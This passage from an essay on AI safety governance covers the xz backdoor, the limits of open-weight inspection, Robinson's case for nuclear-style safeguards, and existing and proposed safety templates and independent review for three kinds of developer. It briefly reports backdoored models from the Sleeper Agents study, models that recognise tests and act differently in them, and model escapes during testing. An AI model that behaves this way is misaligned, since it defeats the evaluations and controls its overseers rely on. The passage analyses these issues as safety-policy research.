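In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin useful changes. The next year, people nobody seemed to know complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to let someone else take over. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by the spring of 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Many investigators think the complaints were part of a plan to make Collin hand over that authority.

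On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan published a release of xz containing a backdoor, hidden code that could have given an attacker control of many of the world's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on an open-source database, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and warned the public on March 29, 34 days after the release.

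The project's rules about code gave little protection because the attacker was the person enforcing them. Collin had judged Jia Tan by two years of good work, which is how open-source projects normally decide whom to trust. An employer would at least have tried to learn Jia Tan's real name. Collin also had no colleague to share the work and no manager to tell complainers to leave him alone. Safety research had already linked burnout to unsafe work in other jobs. Companies that depended on xz could have paid for a second maintainer at very little cost.

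The response was much better organized. Freund had no position in the xz project and needed nobody's permission to examine it. He first warned a private list of security staff at the organizations that package Linux for users, and they quickly went back to older versions of xz. Most had included the new release only in test versions of their systems, because their formal rules require a waiting period before software is added to stable ones. That wait probably prevented enormous damage.

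Freund might never have investigated if the backdoor had not slowed down logins. Part of it was missing from the project's public record of changes, so people who read that record could not have seen all of it. Nobody knows how many other backdoors have gone undetected because they caused no noticeable delay.

### Open inspection and the problem of recall

The LAION-5B case is a strong argument for open development. Thiel could check the dataset because it was public. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't find out whether it contains the same images. A company that has had no such scandal may have cleaner data, or its data may just be harder to inspect.

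Phang and colleagues repeat the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In both cases, though, one specialist found the problem after many other people had missed it. Attention is also uneven. Linåker and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of models on Hugging Face account for 99% of downloads, and that users flock to a new model and soon move on. Old or obscure models may therefore get hardly any inspection.

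Open weights are also much harder to inspect than open-source code, because no one can read them line by line to find out what a model will do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and this behavior survived standard safety training. An outsider who tested such a model without knowing the trigger would probably find nothing wrong.

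Widder and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by faults in software and harm caused by its misuse. Openness helps people find faults, but it gives no similar protection against someone who misuses software that works as intended.

The same distinction explains why the xz recall worked. Users wanted the backdoor gone, so they installed the older version. Someone who downloaded a model because it can help with a cyberattack has no reason to replace it with a safer one. If one in a hundred of The Stack's 50,200 downloads led to a copy that nobody updated, about 500 old copies would remain. Removing the other 99% would still be a large improvement for a programmer whose email address was in the data, but if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one remaining copy could be enough to do so.

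Nobody can order a whole collective to stop. A volunteer can refuse to continue, but the right to stop work, one of the four rights a developer can share out, hardly extends to other people's copies. A collective is easier to stop before training. BigScience needed a public supercomputer and BigCode needed its sponsors' machines, so the owners of those computers could have refused to run the job. Hosting sites can also refuse to publish a model.

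The argument about recall is therefore mainly an argument against anyone publishing dangerous weights. It applies equally to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models have been far more capable than anything from EleutherAI or BigScience. The benefits of inspection seem to outweigh the risks for code, datasets and models without dangerous abilities. They don't for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, because nobody can undo the release after finding a fault.

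Safeguards for open models therefore need to be in place before publication. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data. This did not noticeably weaken the model's other abilities, and the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the subject. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method is only a partial defense.

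Collectives could also require two people to approve every release, so that no single maintainer could publish a backdoor or a dangerous model from the official accounts. EleutherAI could do this easily because it has staff. A project like xz would first have to find a second person it could trust, and xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, had trusted the co-maintainer who planted its backdoor.

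## Whether one safety governance template can fit all three forms

A law requiring two people to approve every release would hardly affect Google, but it would prevent a lone maintainer like xz's Lasse Collin from publishing anything by himself. A safety governance template, meaning one set of required roles, documents and reviews for every developer, would create many such unequal burdens. Governments and standards bodies have nevertheless written several documents that are close to templates, and three of the largest AI developers are planning another.

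### The case for one template

Supporters of a single template can argue from three premises:

1. A model's danger depends on what it can do, whoever made it.
2. Uneven rules reward the least careful developers, who can release sooner and spend less.
3. Shared rules let outsiders compare developers, because everyone has to answer the same questions.

They conclude that all developers of similarly dangerous models should have the same roles, documents and reviews.

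The premise about danger is true of published weights, because a file that helps someone make a pathogen works the same way whether a corporation or a hobbyist uploaded it. It is only partly true of hosted models. If two companies hosted identical models, and one closed abusive accounts within an hour while the other never looked for them, the second company's model would probably do more harm.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) found that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports, presumably because some dirty production had moved to places with looser rules. AI developers might likewise pass risky work to a smaller partner that the rules don't cover, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

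Better comparisons would be useful, since SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about whether Meta or Google DeepMind was ahead. But identical answers on a template can hide large differences between developers. For example, a "head of safety" may be an executive with two hundred staff or a founder who also holds that title.

If true, the three premises are reasons to hold developers to the same level of safety, but we need a further argument to show that developers must be organized the same way to reach it.

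### The objection from fit

Contingency theory suggests that one safety governance template cannot fit all three forms. Suppose a template takes five full-time employees to run. That is 42% of a twelve-person startup and less than 0.2% of a company with 3,000 staff. A collective may have no employees. The Aston group found that larger organizations tend to be more formalized, so a template that suits a large company will probably require more paperwork than a small one can use. Large companies can also send lawyers to drafting meetings, so the resulting template is likely to describe an organization much like their own.

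However, research on fit supports this objection less than one might expect. Pennings found that some structures worked better almost regardless of the market. Sine and colleagues found that new internet ventures did better with more defined roles, so a template that pushes startups to define theirs might help them. A developer can also claim that a rule doesn't fit when it simply dislikes the rule. The objection is persuasive against a template that prescribes committees and job titles, but weak against one that only requires somebody to be able to stop a release.

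### Robinson's case for learning from nuclear plants

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of advanced models. His essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, makes the best case for importing a mechanistic model of safety into AI, partly because he helped write the rules he thought were failing.

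OpenAI usually releases a system, watches for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. In The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he says advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

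Those industries use layers of backup and slow, careful planning. Robinson wants the occasional, inevitable human error to "not open a door to disaster", according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He also thought OpenAI lacked the necessary experience. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with practical experience keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. A company could act on this complaint within months by hiring some of those people.

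However, he does not quite argue for a template in his essay. InternetUA reports that he wants the debate to go beyond particular rules and new laws to the companies' culture. He was also writing about the leading laboratories, so applying nuclear methods to a small startup or a group of volunteers requires a separate argument.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Constantin, a spokesperson added that the company was tightening security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI did make such pauses, and that week it also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests. But Robinson had complained about a culture that repeatedly needs such emergency measures,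 and under the approach it described, OpenAI still judges for itself when to slow down.

A more serious objection is that nuclear methods depend on a well-understood technology. Engineers know roughly how often a pump fails and what happens when it does, so they can estimate the chance of a severe accident. American regulators use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model escaping its developer's control. Robinson partly concedes this when he says the industry has not even defined alignment, the problem of making AI respect human values. He recommends borrowing existing safety practices and developing new science before anyone builds much stronger systems.

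Backups are also harder to design for AI. A reactor's spare pump works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them, as Robinson himself warns. Ten tests provide little more evidence than one if the model recognizes all ten. According to 华尔街见闻, Apollo Research concluded that an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, recognized tests so often that its good behavior in them could not establish whether it was aligned.

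Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works at OpenAI, compared a few years of progress in AI to aviation jumping from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers. He said airlines had time to absorb the lessons of their crashes, and AI developers don't. That is a good reason not to wait for AI to accumulate its own century of accidents, but it doesn't justify ignoring what other industries have already learned.

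The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, suggests which parts of a strict system might transfer. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describes how the Navy responded after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. It began certifying everything needed to keep water out of a submarine and to bring it back to the surface if water got in. Program managers could choose only among options that a separate technical authority had judged acceptable. The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not certified.

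Better engineering surely contributed to that record, so we can't tell from it how much the certification achieved. But the program sets strict rules for a narrow set of dangers and leaves other problems to other programs. An AI developer could be equally strict about network access and the custody of weights, which its engineers understand fairly well. It could also confirm every month that the off switch works, even without a theory of how its model thinks.

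### How other dangerous industries differ

Robinson treats nuclear power and aviation as models for AI, but safety researchers disagree about how far even established industries can copy one another. Most safety management systems have much the same elements, such as a policy, assigned responsibilities, incident reporting, training and audits. In *Safety management in different high-risk domains – All the same?* (2012), Gudela Grote, a psychologist at ETH Zurich, argued from a contingency perspective that organizations should design these elements to suit their own circumstances, and she proposed three things to consider.

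Grote considered whether the safety at stake is process safety, which failed in the Texas City explosion, or personal safety, which covers injuries such as falls. Grote also considered whether the organization tries to minimize uncertainty through planning and detailed rules or to cope with it by giving staff room to respond, and whether an outside regulator or the industry itself sets the rules.

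All three forms of AI developer mainly face something like process safety problems, which is a reason for their safety governance to share common elements. They differ more in how they can handle uncertainty. A large company has the resources to plan in detail, whereas a collective depends on volunteers to notice problems and respond. Grote's scheme therefore suggests that all three should use the same elements but carry them out differently.

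*Safer Healthcare* (2016), by the psychologist Charles Vincent and the physician René Amalberti, describes three approaches to safety. The table adapts their comparison.

| | Ultra-adaptive | High-reliability | Ultra-safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Accept it as part of the work | Manage it | Avoid it where possible |
| Who has most power | Individual experts | The team | Regulators and supervisors |
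| Main method | Adapting and recovering | Procedures that the team can adapt | Preventing exposure to danger |
| Examples outside medicine | Himalayan climbing, deep-sea fishing | Firefighting, shipping | Airlines, nuclear power |
| Examples in medicine | Trauma care | Planned surgery | Radiotherapy |

Accident rates fall from left to right across the three approaches, but Vincent and Amalberti do not recommend that everyone move right. A fishing crew would soon go out of business if it stayed in port whenever an airline would cancel a flight. Vincent and Amalberti think that each approach can improve in its own ways and that a single hospital needs all three.

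A startup whose model could cause a catastrophe can't justify lighter rules by calling itself ultra-adaptive. Climbers mostly risk their own lives, while an AI developer's mistakes can harm people who never agreed to take part. A trauma team has to treat a bleeding patient even in poor conditions, but a developer can almost always postpone a release, much as European authorities grounded most flights for several days in April 2010 rather than let aircraft fly through volcanic ash.

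Work on a small, harmless model can safely remain ultra-adaptive, so a developer may need more than one approach, as a hospital does. *Safer Healthcare* and Grote's paper are mainly expert syntheses of experience in other industries. They don't test whether an organization that chooses the wrong approach has more accidents, and neither covers AI developers.

### Adoption for show

A developer that finds a template unsuitable may adopt it on paper and carry on as before. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal structures because outsiders regard them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. When a structure interferes with the work, people separate it from their daily activities and avoid inspecting those activities closely. Meyer and Rowan noticed this in schools, which kept careful records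 of teachers' qualifications but seldom checked what happened in classrooms.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described how such structures spread. Governments, or others an organization depends on, may pressure it to adopt them. Organizations may also copy successful rivals when they are unsure what works, or hire professionals who all learned the same methods. All three could easily happen in AI, because California can fine developers, hardly anyone knows which safety practices work, and researchers move among the same few companies. The policies METR compared share many elements, which may reflect either good judgment or copying.

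There is good evidence that companies adopt policies for show. James Westphal and Edward Zajac's *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) found that many large American companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares did not follow through, and that this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. It is much easier to verify that a company bought shares than that it kept a promise to evaluate a model carefully. A startup whose founder controls the board is therefore a likely place for a safety policy that is not followed, though the study did not include startups.

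Enforcement can expose a policy that is being ignored, but it can't guarantee that following the policy helps. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish policies that organizations ignore from policies that they carry out faithfully with little effect on their goals. An AI developer might run every required test and still learn nothing about the danger that matters. Auditors will catch a missing test much more easily than a useless one.

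Organizations sometimes start enforcing policies that had existed only on paper. *The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes an American elementary school where teachers had long worked with little regard for official accountability policies. When a new principal began to enforce them, the staff were thrown into turmoil. A promise that an AI developer has not acted on might likewise matter once a new safety chief or a regulator takes it seriously. Developers can reduce the turmoil by writing enabling rules, which their staff help to shape, before anyone has to enforce them.

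### How far the existing templates bend

Four documents already serve as partial templates. They differ in how much they prescribe and who has to follow them.

| | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 | Room for different structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding law | Considerable, with help for small firms |
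| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above a computing threshold | In force since January 1, 2026 | Considerable, with fewer duties below a revenue threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organization that chooses it | Voluntary, with certification available | Large, within a fixed management cycle |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Any organization that chooses it | Voluntary | Almost complete |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have had legal duties since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or by other means.

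The code divides responsibility for serious risks into four parts: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. It suggests who might hold these responsibilities but leaves the developer some choice. It also calls for a healthy risk culture and gives examples, such as leaders who set the right tone and staff who say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Smaller firms can comply in simplified ways and can ask the Commission's AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations.

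The Act makes a smaller concession to developers of free and open-source models. It exempts them from some documentation duties, but sensibly not if the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Most volunteers who fine-tune a model will use far less, even though a little fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

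California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and govern their work. State officials must begin recommending updates to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027.

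A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models could be. Reuters reported in 2024 that Safe Superintelligence, a new company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $1 billion with ten employees. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed, which costs about $175 million at $2.50 an hour. A startup with $1 billion and no customers could therefore train a model above the threshold without having to publish a safety framework.

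Computing thresholds exclude most collectives. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The standard estimate of training computation is six times the product of those numbers, or about 3.9 × 10²³ operations. That is about 4% of the European threshold and less than 1% of California's. But methods keep improving, and a future model below either threshold could be much more dangerous than BLOOM.

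SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Volunteers have no employer, so that protection would probably help them little. Retaliation against them is more likely to be lost access or abuse from other contributors.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, published the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. To follow it, an organization must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. The organization chooses controls that suit its risks and records why it left out others. Auditors can then certify that the management system meets the standard, but they do not certify that any particular model is safe, a distinction customers may easily forget.

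The American standards agency NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that regular assessments include people who were not front-line developers of the system, and that organizations decide explicitly whether development or deployment should go ahead. A startup can adapt these recommendations to its size, but nothing prevents it from dropping the difficult ones.

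None of the four documents requires an independent reviewer who can block a release. The EU code comes closest. Its signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they must usually have outsiders evaluate the model, but the developer still decides whether to release it.

### The standards body the laboratories want to build

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026, that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

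Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an American-led body in July. He wanted to model it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first considered a partnership with the government. That plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026). The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

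The comparison with FINRA makes the current plan look stronger than it is. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. But a developer that disliked a ruling from SAFA could presumably leave. At the end of September, AI executives also promised the White House that they would adopt internal controls and bring in outside analysts, but InternetUA describes their pledge as non-binding.

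SAFA would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the laboratories' voluntary promises into specific standards, and decide who is qualified to audit a developer. Its planners had not settled whether it should test models itself, since a federal center already does some of that work.

The plan would not initially cover all three forms. 华尔街见闻 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were expected to fall outside the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the plan will create a barrier to entry and that open-source developers will struggle to help write the standards. Leaving collectives out spares them unsuitable rules now, but rules written by three large companies may bind them later.

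Open developers could turn to other groups. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that an alliance with more than 120 members had proposed guidelines of its own. Competing standards might suit different developers better, but they would let a developer choose the easiest one, which supporters of a single template want to prevent.

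### One requirement in three organizations

The requirement that "every developer must have independent review with power to block release" sounds reasonable for any dangerous model. It calls for a reviewer who understands the model, gains nothing from the launch and can block the release. The table applies these three conditions to the three forms as a thought experiment, because no study has compared such reviews across AI developers.

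| | 12-person startup | Division of a large company | Volunteer collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who understands the model? | Most of the staff, or a hired expert | Specialists in the division or its parent | Core contributors, or outside academics |
| Who gains nothing from the launch? | Nobody inside, if everyone holds shares | Possibly an office outside the division | Many outsiders, and some volunteers |
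| Who can hold the model back? | An outsider, if investors and founders have agreed to it | The parent's board, or an office it backs | Whoever controls the only copy of the weights |

At the startup, naming an employee as independent reviewer would achieve little, because she would own shares and work beside the founder. The startup could instead hire an outsider, and its investors could give that person real power by writing the review into their shareholder agreement. Such agreements often let investors veto major steps, such as selling the company, so lawyers would know how to draft the clause. The reviewer should hold the veto over the launch rather than the investors, because they want the launch too.

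The startup would still choose and pay its own critic, and an experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of industrial plants. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

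Startups could pay into a similar fund, and a standards body could assign reviewers from a shared pool. Each major release would then take a few weeks of an expert's time instead of requiring a permanent department. Judging an AI model is probably harder than measuring smoke, so rechecking might work less well. A founder who has the weights could also break the agreement and publish them, leaving the investors to sue afterwards.

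A developer that is a division of a large company can meet all three parts of the requirement with people the company already employs. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum belongs to the division that builds the models, but Alphabet could give the final review to an office that reports to a committee of Alphabet's board. The office staff's bonuses need not depend on the launch, but they would still work for a company that profits from it, so an outside check would help.

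The rule fits the company's structure, but a reviewer who can only block a release has no power during testing, when the escapes of 2026 happened. A division could therefore comply with the rule and still leave its most dangerous work unreviewed.

Independence is easier in the collective because few volunteers have money at stake, although people who have spent a year on a model will want to see it published. Blocking the release is much harder because any contributor with a copy of the weights can publish them.

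A collective like BigScience could meet the requirement during training, while the weights are on a sponsor's machines. The sponsor could agree in advance to release them only after an outside reviewer approved. Contributors could still see the code, data and test results, though some would object that waiting for a sponsor's permission isn't open development. This arrangement would use control over property, as a company does, to make up for the collective's lack of authority over people.

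Some collectives have no way to meet the requirement. Suppose thirty volunteers in different countries download published weights and fine-tune them on their own computers. They have no sponsor, and each volunteer has a copy. A hosting site could refuse to distribute the result, but the volunteers could share it elsewhere. An independent reviewer could advise and perhaps persuade them, but could not block a release. The last party that could have prevented the release of a dangerous version was the developer that published the original weights.

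### Fixed functions with variable structures

A regulator could specify the functions that every developer of a dangerous model must perform and let each choose its own structure, a middle course between one template and separate rules for each form. For example, it could require that someone with no stake in a launch be able to hold it back. A startup might assign this power to an outsider, and a division might assign it to an office under its parent company's board.

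Britain took a similar approach to offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended that operators present a safety case for each installation, and the government made this a legal duty in 1992. Operators had to show how they would control major hazards but had some freedom to choose their methods. Cullen also wanted a different regulator, because the department in charge of offshore safety was also responsible for oil production.

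New Zealand's 1991 building law shows the risk of setting goals without prescribing methods. It specified how buildings should perform and let builders choose how to meet those goals. Many new houses had walls that let in rain and then rotted. In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May traced the trouble partly to weak accountability, since the system relied on people who did not check the new methods well enough. Judging an unfamiliar method takes more skill than checking a list. An inspector can quickly see whether a company has a safety committee, but needs much longer to decide whether a reviewer on a short contract is as independent as a committee.

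Few experts could make such judgments about AI. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee. He also advises the federal center that tests AI models and was on a list of possible science advisers for SAFA, though 华尔街见闻 reported that the planners had not yet contacted everyone on it. He may be an excellent choice for each role, but if the same few people advise the developers, the government and the standards body, a reviewer independent of all three becomes harder to find.

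Small developers may also prefer being given a definite list to designing their own system. A regulator could offer a default structure for each form and let developers depart from it if they explain why. British companies have followed their corporate governance code on this "comply or explain" basis since the early 1990s. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, found that most companies complied, but those that didn't often gave uninformative explanations. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to reject a bad explanation.

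The regulator would also have to refuse some developers. If the thirty volunteers cannot perform a required function, having a different structure does not excuse them. When a model could help cause a catastrophe, they should not train or publish it until someone can hold it back. That would shut some collectives out of the most dangerous work and leave it to large companies, which is a real drawback for anyone who worries about concentrated power. The rule is easier to accept if it depends on the model's tested abilities instead of size, so that a collective working on a harmless model can organize itself as it likes.

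A regulator could use drills with planted faults to judge whether different structures perform the same function. If an outside team planted a dangerous test result shortly before a planned release, the regulator could see whether the release went ahead. Passing would depend on how a developer responded, not on whether it had committees like Google's, so a startup could pass without them. The drills would let outsiders compare developers, as supporters of one template want, but would measure only how well developers handle dangers that someone had thought to plant.
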